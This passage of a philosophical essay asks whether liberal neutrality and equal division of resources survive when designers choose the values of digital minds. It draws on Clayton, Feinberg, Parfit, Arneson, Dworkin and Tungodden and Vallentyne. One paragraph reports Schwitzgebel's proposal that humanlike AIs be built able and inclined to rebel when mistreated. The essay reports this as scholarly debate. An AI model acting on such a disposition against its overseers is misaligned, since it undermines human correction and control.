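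Agar considers a proposal from Singer and Wells that might seem to avoid both. A public body would watch parents' choices and step in only when they threatened to eliminate an acceptable way of life. Agar replies that liberals usually refuse to restrict people's choices to preserve a pattern of life plans, and that it is difficult to name anyone whom the loss of the pattern would have wronged. Such a body would also have a harder task with digital minds, because it would have to decide how many lovers of cathedrals are too many, and neutrality of aim does not settle that.

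### Forbidding partisan traits

The Theory of Neutral Enhancement, a stricter position in the debate over genes, tries to avoid the dilemma with a general rule instead of judging each choice separately. It requires parents to give a child traits that are useful for every life plan, where the technology allows, and forbids them to choose any trait that is useful only for some.

The argument for binding designers starts from a broad reading of neutrality, on which anyone who exercises power over another person, whether a parent or a government, must be able to justify it without assuming that some ways of life are better than others. A parent can justify giving a child a stronger immune system this way. But the only reason to pick a trait that suits musicians over one that suits athletes is that the parent thinks more highly of music. So choosing a partisan trait is illegitimate even if the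 child turns out happy with it. This principle forbids engineering life plans because the maker could not give the person made an acceptable reason for doing so. Unlike Agar's principle, it doesn't depend on whether life plans are hard to engineer.

The theory directly implies that the cathedral builder on the island acts wrongly. If one of his minds asks why it loves cathedrals, he can only say that he loves them or that he needed its share, and it doesn't have to accept either reason from someone with that much power over it. The officials who enforce the ban don't have to decide whether cathedrals are worth building, and they would also stop a boat enthusiast who did the same.

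But Sparrow's example of Deaf culture applies here too, because the theory assumes that some traits suit every plan. A designer would have to decide how fast a mind thinks, how well it remembers and whether it feels fatigue, and there are probably ways of life for which a good memory or tirelessness would be a disadvantage. A mind that valued forgiveness, for example, might prefer to forget. If no trait suits every plan, a strict ban on non-neutral traits forbids making any mind at all. A looser ban would permit traits that suit nearly every plan, but then somebody has to decide which plans to disregard.

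A deeper difficulty is that the theory seems to require a mind with capacities but no ends. This is easy to satisfy when choosing a child's genes, because a child with excellent health and memory will acquire ends in the usual way, starting from hunger, curiosity and attachment to the people around her, none of which anyone has to install. A digital mind may have no default course of development. If it wanted nothing, it would have no reason to look around, learn or compare ways of life, so it would never form a conception of the good.

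A designer would therefore have to supply some starting wants. He could copy those of a human infant, which no designer chose. This would be the most familiar solution, but it would give the new minds a human idea of what is worth wanting, and a mind without a body might have little use for hunger or warmth. He could instead draw the wants by lot from a long list, which would at least keep him from choosing them for their effect on his cathedral, though somebody would have to write the list. Either method gives up the idea that a mind should start with no ends but preserves neutrality of aim. Applying that neutrality to a private maker comes close to a view Clayton has defended for parents.

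### Enrolling a child in a creed

Most liberals who think the state should stay out of religion also think parents may raise a child in theirs, provided they give her the means to decide for herself later. Clayton (2013), in *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing*, rejects this combination. He argues that the state must not promote a religion because people don't choose to live under a state, it forces them to do things, and it strongly affects their lives. Someone in that position can remain independent, and so set her own ends, only if she can endorse the principles behind that power. Children don't choose their families either, and parents also compel them and shape their values, so Clayton concludes that the same restraint should apply to parents.

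Clayton accepts the objection that a three-year-old, unlike an adult believer, has no reasoned convictions for anyone to override, but points out that she will have them later and can then reject what her parents did. His argument has three premises. Such rejection is morally troubling, so parents have weighty reasons to avoid it. They know that it may happen, because free people disagree about religion and nobody can predict which view a given child will reach. And they can bring her up adequately without enrolling her in a creed. He concludes that parents have a weighty reason not to enrol her.

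Clayton uses "enrolment" to mean trying to shape a child's beliefs and desires so that she affirms a doctrine and takes part in its practices, for example by baptising her or encouraging her to pray. The rule also covers atheists who teach a young child to reject religious belief, and it extends to controversial ideals of sexuality and occupation.

A digital mind doesn't choose its maker, and its maker has more control over its values than any parent has over a child's. If the state's power over citizens and a parent's power over a child call for restraint, a designer's power over a mind surely does too. The ban on occupational ideals would even condemn the programmer who made a ship-loving mind because she needed a shipwright, since she too set another mind's ends. People would pay for many digital minds because they were suited to some job and keen to do it, so Clayton's rule would prohibit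 much of what designers are likely to want to make.

But his second premise is false of a sufficiently skilful designer. Human parents have to reckon with later rejection because they can't foresee what a free adult will conclude, whereas the cathedral builder can make sure that his minds never look back with regret. In his later book *Independence for Children*, Clayton says that parents owe children an upbringing from which they are not alienated in later life, and the cathedral minds aren't alienated from anything. So the argument from retrospective rejection, like Agar's limit on parents, relies on uncertainty about how a child will turn out.

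Clayton can respond better than Agar, because he also requires parents to develop what Rawls called the capacity for a conception of the good, the ability to deliberate about the goals available and pursue the ones a person comes to endorse. A mind that approves of its origins only because it can't do otherwise lacks this capacity. So to respect the independence of the minds they make, designers must not only avoid later complaints but also build minds capable of making them.

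### Is a questioning mind a partisan design?

The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has come to a similar position from thinking about machines. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that any AI that deserves the moral consideration we give human beings should have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those we might impose. They especially worry that people will be tempted to make such an AI cheerfully willing to sacrifice itself for its creators. Schwitzgebel goes further in the draft of his recent book *Humanlike* (2026), arguing that designers should give such an AI both the capacity and the inclination to rebel if people mistreat it.

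An anonymous reader argued the opposite in a comment on *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness* (2018), a post on Schwitzgebel's blog. The reader suggested that it is wrong to force a purpose on a child because human beings have to find their own. But an AI has the advantage of arriving with a purpose, and the reader asked why it should have to puzzle over one. It could still decide many other things, such as which scientific questions are worth pursuing. Schwitzgebel felt some of the pull of this argument, but he thought there was something more humble and respectful in leaving an AI's values open.

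Anyone who wants openness in the name of neutrality faces a difficulty. Some people think the best life is one of settled devotion and that constantly re-examining one's faith is a fault. A rule that every mind must be able and willing to question its ends puts their conception of the good at a disadvantage. They could fairly ask why a liberal's preference for reflection may go into the design when their own preference for loyalty may not.

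Clayton answers a version of this objection by saying that his view never promised to be neutral about every ideal. It allows independence to guide parents but excludes comprehensive ideals, such as religious ones. Independence itself explains where that line falls, so the view does not contradict itself. Independence also requires only enough rationality to see how one's goals fit together, avoid inconsistent ones and choose effective means. Someone who takes all her reasons from duty can therefore be as independent as someone who calculates every advantage, and a mind could meet this standard while spending its whole life in a monastery.

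So the required disposition needn't be restless, and a believer could live with it more easily than the objection suggests. Clayton's reply shows that his position is consistent, but the position still isn't neutral between all conceptions of the good. Like Patten, he derives neutrality from a prior commitment, in this case to people setting their own ends. A liberal who takes this line has to tell the advocate of devotion that independence matters more than his values, so she can no longer claim that nobody has ranked them.

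In practice, the ability to revise its ends may also make no difference to what a mind does. On the invented island, the builder needed thirteen new minds when all of them shared his aim of building the cathedral. Suppose the law now makes him build minds that can reconsider. If a tenth of them abandon his aim, he needs seventeen, and if three in ten do, he needs fifty. His plan fails regardless of how many minds he makes only if two in five or more abandon it. A designer who could predict how his minds would deliberate might have them reconsider every day and still lose very few.

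A rule that kept equal shares neutral would therefore have to do more than require that a mind be able to question its values. It would also have to restrict the designer's aims, and in particular forbid him to select minds for the conclusions their reflection will reach. But aims are hard to establish. Clayton mentions parents who send a child to a religious school because they think it will balance the commercial values she meets everywhere else, with no wish to make her religious. From the outside, they look just like parents who are enrolling her in the religion. A designer could likewise claim that his minds all came to love cathedrals on their own.

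Clayton does allow parents one kind of enrolment. They may bring a child up to be just, because everyone's independence depends on other people respecting it, and he thinks our reason to respect someone's independence depends on their meeting their duties to others reasonably well. Applied to digital minds, this exception would let designers build in respect for other people's lives and property, and so reduce the first of Bradley and Saad's two dangers, without letting them build in devotion to the designer. But he thinks that parents, while they should raise children to be reasonable about justice, shouldn't try to perfect their views by teaching, for example, that Rawls is right and Dworkin wrong. By analogy, a designer couldn't make a thousand minds committed to his own theory of how to divide resources, which would get him what he wants more directly than building a cathedral would.

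Critics of Clayton worry that a child whom nobody enrols in anything will grow up without direction or a sense of commitment. He replies that learning to be just already teaches a child what commitment involves. But installing a sense of justice and leaving the rest open would not solve the designer's problem of the mind without ends, because justice is mostly about leaving room for other people's projects. If every mind in a population cared only about justice, none would have projects for the others to leave room for, so they would still need some starting wants of their own.

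### A right to an open future

The best-known limit on parents comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who argued in 1980 that children have a "right to an open future". Children can't yet exercise some adult rights, such as the right to choose a religion, but other people can violate those rights in advance. In Feinberg's example, which *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) repeats, cutting off a child's legs violates her right to walk as an adult. A trustee should hold such rights for the child until she grows up, defend them against her parents if necessary, and send her into the world with as many opportunities as possible.

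Taken literally, this condemns making a mind that can want only one thing more plainly than any of the other proposals do. But it is awkward to apply to minds that have no childhood. Feinberg's trustee protects the options of somebody who will later be able to use them. If a designer switches on a mind with full adult powers, there is no period of trust, and if the designer has locked its values, there will never be an autonomous adult to receive the options. One could say that the designer violated all of the mind's future rights by making it, or that no such rights ever existed, because nobody would ever be in a position to exercise them.

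"As many opportunities as possible" also requires a way to count opportunities. For a human child, Feinberg measured openness against her natural inclinations, so that a good upbringing strengthens the tendencies she already shows. A designed mind has only the inclinations its designers gave it, so if they made it love cathedrals, strengthening that love would count as respecting its future. Even for human children, according to *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child's Right to an Open Future*, philosophers are far from agreeing on how choosing a child's genes would threaten the right to an open future.

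Some defenders of genetic choice think a child's right to an open future demands too much. Ronald Green, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, compares parents to gardeners as well as guardians. They protect a child's growth but may also direct it, partly for their own sake. A child engineered for athletics could still choose how her life goes, so her future would be "open enough". But Green requires that an intervention be reasonably in the child's best interests, as most informed members of society would judge them. For digital minds, those members of society would at first be human beings, who have an interest in what the new minds want and how they spend their shares. Green's test would therefore be biased in a way that it isn't for parents' choices.

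Green's gardener suggests a weaker and more workable standard. A designer might be allowed to give a mind a leaning, such as a taste for building things, so long as the mind could realistically come to care more about something else. The test would be how often such minds actually come to do so. This would permit the shipwright and rule out the cathedral minds. Somebody would have to decide how often is enough, and any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but it wouldn't treat building cathedrals as better than building boats.

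### Who is wronged?

All of these proposals assume that a designer who chooses a mind's values wrongs somebody. The non-identity problem makes it hard to argue that the mind, the obvious candidate, is wronged.

The puzzle comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. *How Liberal is (the Liberal Critique of) a Liberal Eugenics?* (Van Camp, 2014) sets out his example. A fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a baby and gives it a bad start in life. Most people would say that waiting would have been better for her child. But if she had waited ten years, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child. For the child she had, the alternative was never to exist. Unless its life is so bad that it would have been better off unborn, she hasn't harmed it.

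The same reasoning protects the cathedral builder. If one of his minds complained that he should have given it broader interests, he could reply that a mind with broader interests would have been a different mind, and this one would not have existed. Its life is worth living, and it also has no wish to be different.

How far the non-identity problem protects the designer depends on how he made the mind. If he trained it from scratch to love cathedrals, training towards another aim might well have produced a different mind. If he first made a mind that could think and feel and then changed what it wanted, he did something to a mind that already existed. The non-identity problem doesn't protect him in that case, any more than it would protect someone who altered a grown woman's values without her consent. Some cases fall in between. If he changed a single setting shortly before first switching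 the mind on, it is unclear whether leaving the setting alone would have produced the same mind. Parfit's example gives no guidance here, because human beings don't come into existence this way.

Some defenders of genetic choice object to certain choices even when the resulting child would have a life worth living. They can argue on impersonal grounds that a parent can act wrongly without wronging the child, by making the world worse than it could have been. The best-known version, Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, says that parents should select the child who can expect the best life of those they could have. Even if this principle is right for parents, a neutral liberal can't use it against the cathedral builder, because she would have to say that his minds have worse lives than boat-loving minds would have had, and her neutrality rules out such judgments.

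Another reply is that a person can wrong somebody without leaving them worse off. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that our duties to AIs are not reduced because they owe us their existence. Our duties are probably greater, since our position would be like that of a parent towards a child. If so, "you wouldn't exist otherwise" is a poor excuse, just as it would be from a father who had a son to get an unpaid farmhand. Similarly, under the Theory of Neutral Enhancement, exercising power without an acceptable justification is objectionable whether or not it does harm. The builder's reply may be true, but he made the mind to get his cathedral.

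This reply seems more convincing when the mind can understand and resent what its maker did. If a cathedral mind learns the whole story and is delighted by it, it seems odd to call it a victim. One could insist that it is still wronged, as a slave raised to be content is wronged. But that requires explaining why contented servitude is wrong without appealing to what the servant wants.

The remaining candidates are people who already exist. Sparrow points out that they can have a stake in what future people value, either because their projects need successors or because a decision to avoid creating people like them expresses disrespect. An islander who hoped newcomers would help him build a harbour loses something if they all arrive devoted to building a cathedral. But liberals don't think anyone is entitled to have others share their enthusiasms, so his disappointment isn't enough.

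The nine islanders could also complain that the new minds reduce their shares, from 10 units each to a little over 4 when thirteen arrive. That loss would be the same whatever the newcomers wanted, so it gives the nine a reason to object to the number of minds but not to their values. In one respect the nine are lucky that the newcomers want cathedrals, just as the shepherd was lucky that his neighbours grew vines. If the newcomers had wanted boats, timber would have become more expensive.

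The nine can object to the builder's position. His own share fell like everyone else's, yet he has settled how the island spends fourteen shares, while each of them has settled one. Nobody asked them to accept this, and nobody could justify it to them by saying that each mind spends its own share as it likes, if he fixed beforehand what each would like. Their complaint doesn't require a victim among the cathedral minds, so the non-identity problem doesn't affect it. It doesn't require anyone to judge cathedrals either, since the nine would have the same complaint if he had wanted a hospital. It does depend on step 3 of the charge of emptiness, that the spending of those shares was really the builder's doing, and on liberals being willing to treat private power over other minds' values as a matter of justice. Dov Fox's paper *Retracing Liberalism and Remaking Nature* (2010) argues that the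 liberal vocabulary of rights, interests and consent can't address the questions that biotechnology raises, such as why the natural lottery matters to us. That vocabulary can at least express the complaint of the nine.

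## The case for giving up neutrality

Both sides discussed so far want to keep neutrality. The defender of equal resources thinks it survives the cathedral case, and her opponent thinks it could survive if designers had to respect it too. Other philosophers think liberals should give neutrality up, including Richard Arneson, who subtitled *Liberal neutrality on the good* "An autopsy". Designed minds seem to help critics like him, because a programmer with no default to fall back on has to prefer some ends to others.

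### Good lives and poor ones

Perfectionism is the view that some ways of living are better than others and that public rules may reflect this. Tahzib separates the claim that the state may promote good lives from the claim that it must. The difference could be large for digital minds. Permission would let the state give worthwhile interests to the minds it makes itself. If the state had a duty to promote good lives, it would presumably also have to stop private designers from making minds with worthless interests.

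The perfectionist starts with people who get everything they want and still seem to live badly. John Rawls imagined an extraordinarily talented man who wants only to count blades of grass. If welfare is getting what you want, this man has an excellent life as long as he can keep counting. In 1989, Arneson defined welfare as the satisfaction of the preferences a person would have after thinking calmly with full information. According to *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026), a critical study of his theory of welfare, cases like Rawls's made him change his mind.

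He found it harder to account for people whose hopes have shrunk to fit their circumstances, such as a slave who wants only a few hours' rest. He first replied that such people would want more if they could think clearly about their situation. But he admitted that an injustice might damage someone so badly that they would be content with very little even if they had perfect information. From the late 1990s he held that there are facts about what is good for a person, whatever that person thinks.

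A designer could produce the same contentment without damaging anyone, since the new mind never had wider hopes to lose. A mind built to enjoy serving its owner could pass any test of calm and informed reflection that its designer had prepared it for. A neutral liberal finds it hard to explain what is wrong with this, but a perfectionist can easily say that servitude is a poor way to live, even for a contented servant. She can also say that the designer should have made a different mind with a better life, which a neutral liberal can't.

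Perfectionists see the lack of a default as a reason to drop neutrality. If somebody has to choose a mind's ends, they should choose good ones. A programmer who refuses to consider whether counting grass is worthwhile must still give the mind some ends, and his refusal makes it more likely that he will choose trivial ones.

Dworkin's starting point may even support the perfectionist. He writes, in a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, that no government is legitimate unless it shows equal concern for the fate of all the citizens it governs. The perfectionist can agree and add that concern for someone's fate includes concern about whether they spend their life counting grass. In *Description of Research*, a summary of his career, Arneson recalls that he has always resisted theories on which a society could be just "independently of whether or not its members are leading genuinely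 good lives".

Some perfectionists value autonomy above particular pursuits, so they needn't want every mind to share their interests. Joseph Raz, one of the best-known critics of neutrality, is an example. Crooked Timber's *Liberal Neutrality Conference* mentions that he defends the harm principle (roughly, that the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm) by appealing to autonomy. A view like this would favour digital minds that can direct their own lives. That is close to what Clayton asks of parents, except that the perfectionist openly says such lives are better.

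But it isn't clear that a perfectionist would object to the cathedral builder. Building a cathedral takes skill, patience and cooperation, and many people would put it high on a list of worthwhile things to do. If they are right, the builder has made thirteen minds with good lives, and a perfectionist might congratulate him. Perfectionism can settle whether a mind's life is good, but that doesn't help the other nine islanders, who objected to the builder's control over fourteen shares, whatever he used it for.

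### Dworkin's two levels

Dworkin agrees that a person can endorse a poor life. He thinks that playing the piano well may improve someone's life and that being a couch potato may not, even if the couch potato is satisfied. Unlike Arneson, Dworkin holds that something can improve a person's life only if that person endorses it. On his view, other people's love does nothing for the life of a misanthrope who thinks it worthless.

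Arneson replies with the example of Samantha, who has written an excellent poem but denies that it adds anything to her life because she has unthinkingly accepted a silly theory of art. He thinks the poem improves her life anyway, since her bad reasons for dismissing it don't cancel the value of the achievement. He adds that she would be better off still if she valued it.

The cathedral minds endorse their aim, so this disagreement doesn't affect how well their lives go, but it does affect what a state could do for a mind designed to count blades of grass. If Arneson is right, teaching it the violin might improve its life even if it thinks the violin pointless. On Dworkin's view, the state would first have to get the mind to value music.

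If Dworkin thinks that some lives are better than others, he has to explain why the state may not act on that view. His explanation, as Clayton sets it out, separates two levels of ethics. At the abstract level, people ask why it matters how a life goes, who is responsible for making it go well, and how to measure success. At the concrete level, they ask, for example, whether a good life must be religious. Dworkin thinks politics may rest on the right abstract answers, and that those answers require a theory of justice to take no side on the concrete questions.

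His own abstract answer is the "challenge model", according to which living well means responding in the right way to the right challenge. He draws two arguments for equal resources from it. The first is that if a government decided which lives are good and distributed resources accordingly, it would take over each person's task of working out what is worth doing.

Clayton tests this argument with an imaginary humanist, who wants the state to subsidise worthwhile secular activities and to help people who have never had a chance to take part in them. Her policy changes the price of some of believers' options but doesn't force them to do anything. Clayton concludes that people would still be choosing their lives for themselves, so Dworkin's argument doesn't rule out her policy. Dworkin does require that any change in someone's convictions come from comparing the merits of different lives, which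 might limit the size of the subsidy but wouldn't forbid it.

Dworkin's second argument starts from the idea that a person's circumstances partly define the challenge they face. In his example, a life of chivalry could have been excellent at a medieval Bohemian court but wouldn't be in present-day Brooklyn. He calls circumstances of this kind parameters, and he thinks a just share of resources is one of them, so someone with an unjust share faces the wrong challenge. He concludes that nobody can first work out which lives are good and then divide resources to produce them, because an account of the good life already depends on what a just share would be.

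Clayton accepts for the sake of argument that justice is a parameter, but replies that people can still ask which things would benefit them if everyone had equal access to them. Education and art are plausible answers. Dworkin himself thinks that chess offers a more valuable challenge than tic-tac-toe. So a perfectionist could accept the challenge model and still demand that the state equalise people's access to good challenges. Clayton thinks that equal resources may still have other support, such as Rawls's requirement that citizens be able to justify their standard of comparison to each other in public.

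Dworkin's first argument is stronger against a perfectionist designer than against Clayton's humanist, although neither writer discusses the designer's case. The humanist's subsidy changes prices but leaves the believer to decide how to respond. If she permanently built humanism into new minds, they would have no choice about it. Her best reply is that a new mind can't choose the ends it starts with, so supplying them takes no choice away from it. This justifies giving it good starting ends but not making them permanent. A perfectionist who accepts the challenge model therefore has a reason to let the minds she makes reconsider their ends, even though some may then choose trivial ones, such as counting blades of grass.

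### Who pays for a costly taste?

Welfarists also have to give up some neutrality, though less than perfectionists do. They don't have to say that religion is better than sport, but they have to say that the state should compare people by their welfare, even though some citizens care more about other things.

G. A. Cohen thinks Louis, with his cultivated love of wine, is a sound counterexample to equality of welfare but no reason to switch to equality of resources. One could still compare people's welfare and hold them responsible only for what they have chosen. Arneson independently reached a similar view. He thought Dworkin had conflated two questions, whether justice guarantees outcomes or only opportunities, and whether to measure them in welfare or in resources. Together these allow four possible theories, but Dworkin had compared only equal outcomes in welfare with equal opportunity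 for resources. Arneson thought he had overlooked the most promising one, equal opportunity for welfare.

Suppose a designer makes two minds, one that loves singing and one that loves old Burgundy. Under equal resources they get the same share, so the first can sing all day while the second can rarely afford its wine. Neither chose its taste. By Cohen's reasoning the wine-lover has had bad luck, just as Paul did with photography, and justice requires giving it something extra. This conclusion survives the non-identity problem because the comparison is with the singer, so it doesn't matter that the wine-lover would not have existed with a cheaper taste.

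Dworkin can admit that the wine-loving mind has bad luck and still deny that it has a claim to compensation. Clayton imagines that an insect pest has attacked the great vineyards and made Louis's wine more expensive. That is a misfortune for Louis, but he still doesn't want to change places with anyone, so under the envy test he has no claim to compensation. The wine-loving mind is in the same position if it would refuse to become a singer with the singer's bundle.

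Cohen's view leaves open who should pay, and designed minds differ from Paul here. Nobody gave Paul his taste, so it seems fair for everyone to share the cost, as they might after a flood. The wine-lover's designer could have chosen a cheaper taste, so a welfarist could charge the designer. This extends Cohen's view, since his examples are all human. The singer and the rest of the population would then pay nothing. This won't work if the designer has died or gone bankrupt, and if the designer is the state, taxpayers pay after all. Paying for costly tastes might also encourage people to install them, but that is a separate question about incentives.

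Some tastes would be too expensive for anyone to satisfy, such as a desire for a cathedral on every island in the Pacific. Arneson's later theory deals with these better than equal opportunity for welfare does. He changed his view because of an example from the economist Marc Fleurbaey. Bert, a young man who has had every fair opportunity, rides his motorcycle recklessly, doesn't buy insurance and crashes. Without a cheap operation, he will spend the rest of his life in a vegetative state. A theory that guarantees only opportunities gives him no claim to the operation, and Arneson came to think this couldn't be right.

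He now holds that benefiting someone matters more the larger the benefit is, the worse their life would otherwise go, and the more deserving they are. If Bert's operation cost more and helped him less, the case for it would be weaker. By the same reasoning, a mind that gains very little from an enormous amount of stone has only a weak claim to it, even though its taste isn't its fault.

But to apply this theory, somebody has to compare how much a cathedral-loving mind gains from a ton of stone with how much a human gains from a course of medicine. Resourcists hoped to avoid such comparisons, which would be harder to make between different kinds of mind than between two people.

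The theory would also treat a lone cathedral mind harshly. If one new mind joins ten people on an island with 100 units, its equal share is about 9 units. It wants only a finished cathedral, which takes 60 units, so its share does it no good. Arneson thinks the duty to provide an opportunity lapses when the opportunity would certainly benefit nobody, so on his view the mind seems to have no claim to its 9 units. Fifteen such minds could build a cathedral by pooling their shares, so they would have claims. Under equal resources, every mind would get its share in either case, which some people will think fairer and others wasteful.

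### A cycle in equal resources

Perfectionists and welfarists criticise resourcism because they think justice should compare something other than resources. Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *Liberal Resourcism*, argue that the view fails on its own terms. They ask when one person has more "advantage" than another, meaning more of whatever justice distributes. On their account, a liberal resourcist is committed to two claims. When the state compares two bundles for the same person, it must defer to her own view of which is better for her. When it compares different people, it may not compare their welfare or favour any conception of the good.

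Suppose the only goods are timber and stone, and (2, 4) means two units of timber and four of stone. Mind *i* wants to build cathedrals and ranks (2, 4) above (3, 3). Mind *j* wants to build boats and ranks (3, 3) above (2, 4).

A resourcist might say that the same bundle gives anybody the same advantage. But then *i* with (2, 4) has more advantage than *i* with (3, 3), who has the same advantage as *j* with (3, 3). And *j* with (3, 3) has more advantage than *j* with (2, 4), who has the same advantage as *i* with (2, 4). So *i* with (2, 4) has more advantage than *i* with (2, 4), which is impossible.

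The resourcist could retreat to a safer claim, that a person with more of every good has more advantage than a person with less of every good. It sounds neutral, since it attaches no particular weight to timber or stone. To see what goes wrong, take a little off *i*'s favourite bundle to get (1.9, 3.9) and add a little to the other to get (3.1, 3.1). If the changes are small enough, *i* still prefers the first. Then:

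1. *i* with (1.9, 3.9) has more advantage than *i* with (3.1, 3.1), because that is how *i* ranks them.
2. *i* with (3.1, 3.1) has more advantage than *j* with (3, 3), because *i* has more of both goods.
3. *j* with (3, 3) has more advantage than *j* with (2, 4), because that is how *j* ranks them.
4. *j* with (2, 4) has more advantage than *i* with (1.9, 3.9), because *j* has more of both goods.

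Every step goes up the ranking, yet the steps end where they began. Tungodden and Vallentyne's proof adjusts *j*'s bundles instead of *i*'s and uses an even weaker claim, that having more of everything gives *at least as much* advantage. It also assumes that a small enough change in a bundle won't reverse a person's preference. Making the minds more single-minded doesn't prevent the cycle, because all four steps would still hold if *i* cared only about stone and *j* only about timber.

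The claim that causes the problem, that someone with more of every good is better placed, also seems less neutral when examined. Tungodden and Vallentyne imagine one person with 100 oranges and 1 apple who cares almost exclusively about apples, and another with 99 oranges and no apples who cares almost exclusively about oranges. The first has more of both fruits, but anyone who says she is better placed is siding with the orange-lover about what counts.

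They conclude that liberals must reject the standard forms of resourcism, including Rawls's primary goods and Dworkin's market values. A bundle has the same market price whoever holds it, much like the assumption that produced the first contradiction. On Dworkin's theory, a price measures what other people forgo, so he could reply that equal prices show that others forgo the same amount, without showing that the holders gain equally.

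The envy test may also escape the cycle, although Tungodden and Vallentyne don't discuss it. Each mind compares bundles by its own ranking, so nobody has to rank *i*'s position against *j*'s. If *i* holds (2, 4) and *j* holds (3, 3), neither wants to swap, and the division passes. If each held the other's bundle, both would be envious and there would be no answer to who was worse off, but they could trade. So the test can still identify an equal division. It is less useful for measuring inequality, which a state has to do when it decides how much to tax one person for another's benefit.

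### The price of a repair

Tungodden and Vallentyne repair the theory by limiting which people it compares. If two people rank all bundles identically, the one with more of everything has more advantage, and no cycle can arise. They extend this to people whose rankings have the same structure but with different goods in the corresponding roles. Suppose that *i* would give up two units of timber for one of stone, and *j* would give up two of stone for one of timber. Then *i* with (2, 4) has the same advantage as *j* with (4, 2).

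They find no good way to compare anyone else. The economist Amartya Sen suggests using only the comparisons on which every possible ranking agrees. This brings back the claim that caused the cycle, because all rankings agree that more of everything is at least as good. If the state instead applied one official ranking to everybody, it would no longer defer to each person's own.

Another option is to choose a standard bundle and ask how many copies of it would be as good for each person as what they have. But whoever picks the standard can decide who counts as better off. Suppose *i* has the bundle (2, 4) and *j* has (3, 3), with the rates of exchange above. If the standard is (1, 1), *i*'s bundle is worth 3.33 copies and *j*'s is worth 3, so *i* is ahead. If the standard is (1, 2), *i*'s bundle is worth 2 copies and *j*'s is worth 2.25, so *j* is ahead. (The numbers are an illustration, not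 theirs.)

So the repaired theory doesn't compare most pairs of people, and Tungodden and Vallentyne call the simplest version "radically incomplete". They think it can't guide social policy unless someone can extend it.

They don't consider designed minds, but designers could avoid the cycle by giving every mind the same ranking of bundles. The cycle arises only when two minds rank some pair of bundles differently, so without such differences the state could compare all the bundles. This wouldn't rescue the theory in principle, because the proof requires only that two people *could* differ. In practice, though, liberal resourcism would work most smoothly in a population with no disagreement about the good, where a liberal theory is least needed.

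Designers wouldn't have to go that far. They could give each mind a different favourite material but the same pattern of trade-offs, and the repaired theory could then compare the minds even though they wanted different things. Human beings would be the exception. On the island, the theory could compare the thirteen cathedral minds with each other, and with the builder if they shared his ranking exactly. It probably couldn't be used to judge whether any of them was better off than the nine. A government that needed to measure inequality would find this much easier among digital citizens, and it might be tempted to ask designers for more minds like these.

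### Who would judge?

Many liberals would agree with perfectionists that counting blades of grass is a poor way to spend a life, but they would still refuse to let officials act on that judgement, because of who the officials would be and what would happen if they were wrong.

Liberal Currents' *Defending Neutrality* starts with an easy case, the equal treatment of Jews and Christians in the United States. Americans who want this are telling their government not to decide whether Jesus is divine, though few questions matter more to how a person should live. An office that approved the goals of new minds would struggle to avoid such questions. It would need a policy on whether designers may create devout Christian minds, and either answer would upset many citizens who never expected their government to have a view.

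Arneson himself thinks that hard paternalism, which means restricting people's freedom against their will for their own good, is defensible in principle. But he would restrain it in practice, because autonomy is valuable in itself, states have limited abilities, and intervention stigmatises people. The point about limited abilities seems especially serious for digital minds. Lists of what is good for a person usually include friendship, knowledge and achievement, and people have had a long time to find out how these work in human lives, but nobody knows whether friendship would be good for a mind that can copy itself.

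*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* argues that a list of goods can't by itself support Arneson's restraint. It proposes that something on the list benefits a person only if they wouldn't rationally reject it after careful reflection. This would give human beings a kind of veto over what officials think is good for them. The proposal protects designed minds much less, because a designer could easily get around the veto by building a mind that never rejects what he plans for it.

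Mistakes would also be harder to undo. If a government subsidises the wrong way of life, many people will ignore the subsidy and complain, and the next government can cancel it. But if it designs a million minds to value the wrong way of life, those minds will sincerely support the mistake. An office of this kind in 1850 would probably have thought that a good life for a woman included obeying her husband. Later reformers would have faced minds that sincerely agreed, and changing those minds' values without their consent would have been another wrong.

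A perfectionist can answer that the office could forbid only the worst designs, such as minds made to suffer or to crave humiliation, without ruling on what makes a life good. People with very different ideals agree that these designs are bad, so officials are less likely to misjudge them.

A critic of neutrality can also point out that designers make mistakes too. If the state stays out, designers will still choose the ends of new minds, and they may care mostly about what customers will pay for. The liberal's best reply is that different designers will make different mistakes, while a government repeats the same mistake everywhere. That is true only if there are many designers. If two companies made most of the world's digital minds, their mistakes would spread about as widely as a government's, and voters couldn't remove the people responsible.

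## Whether designed values are the mind's own

The defender of equal resources and the opponent who wants neutrality to bind designers agree that each mind should judge its share by its own convictions, but they disagree about what makes a conviction the mind's own. The defender thinks it is enough that the mind stands by the conviction. Her opponent thinks the source matters too, so he calls the neutrality of equal shares empty when a designer has chosen the convictions.

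### Endorsing a life and choosing it

On Dworkin's account of the good life, people must endorse their lives and also work out for themselves what is worth doing. Clayton treats these as separate requirements.

Endorsement matters to Dworkin because he thinks of a good life as a performance, whose value depends on the performer's motives as well as on what she produces. If two women do the same work hauling stone for a cathedral, one because she believes in it and the other because she fears the foreman, then for him they haven't lived equally well. Dworkin says that a person has "ethical integrity" if he is convinced that his life is an appropriate one and that "no other life he might live would be a plainly better response" to his situation.

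In Dworkin's example, a child forced to take piano lessons comes to value them, so she endorses the piano without having chosen it. Conversely, a man might choose a legal career after long thought and decide at fifty that it was a waste of time.

The cathedral minds look like the pianist, since they endorse a project that somebody else picked. But her parents controlled only what she did at the keyboard, not what she would later think of it, and they risked putting her off music for life. Her approval is worth something because she could have withheld it. The cathedral builder designed both the project and the minds' approval of it, so we learn nothing about the project from their approval beyond what he had already decided. The piano case therefore supports the defender less than it seems to, because it shows that a person can come to own a goal that others chose for her, provided that they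 didn't also choose whether she would approve of it.

The definition of ethical integrity has a similar gap. Under it, people test their life by comparing it with others they might live. A cathedral mind could use its share to buy a boat, so in one sense it might live as a sailor. But if its designer has made it unable to see any value in sailing, it will pass the test without making a real comparison. Dworkin presumably wanted people to pass by looking at the alternatives and finding them no better.

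### When a change of mind is genuine

Dworkin holds that changes of conviction must come from reflecting on the merits of different lives, which may help the opponent. Clayton notes that this condition requires an account of liberal education, since people need to learn how to compare lives in this way.

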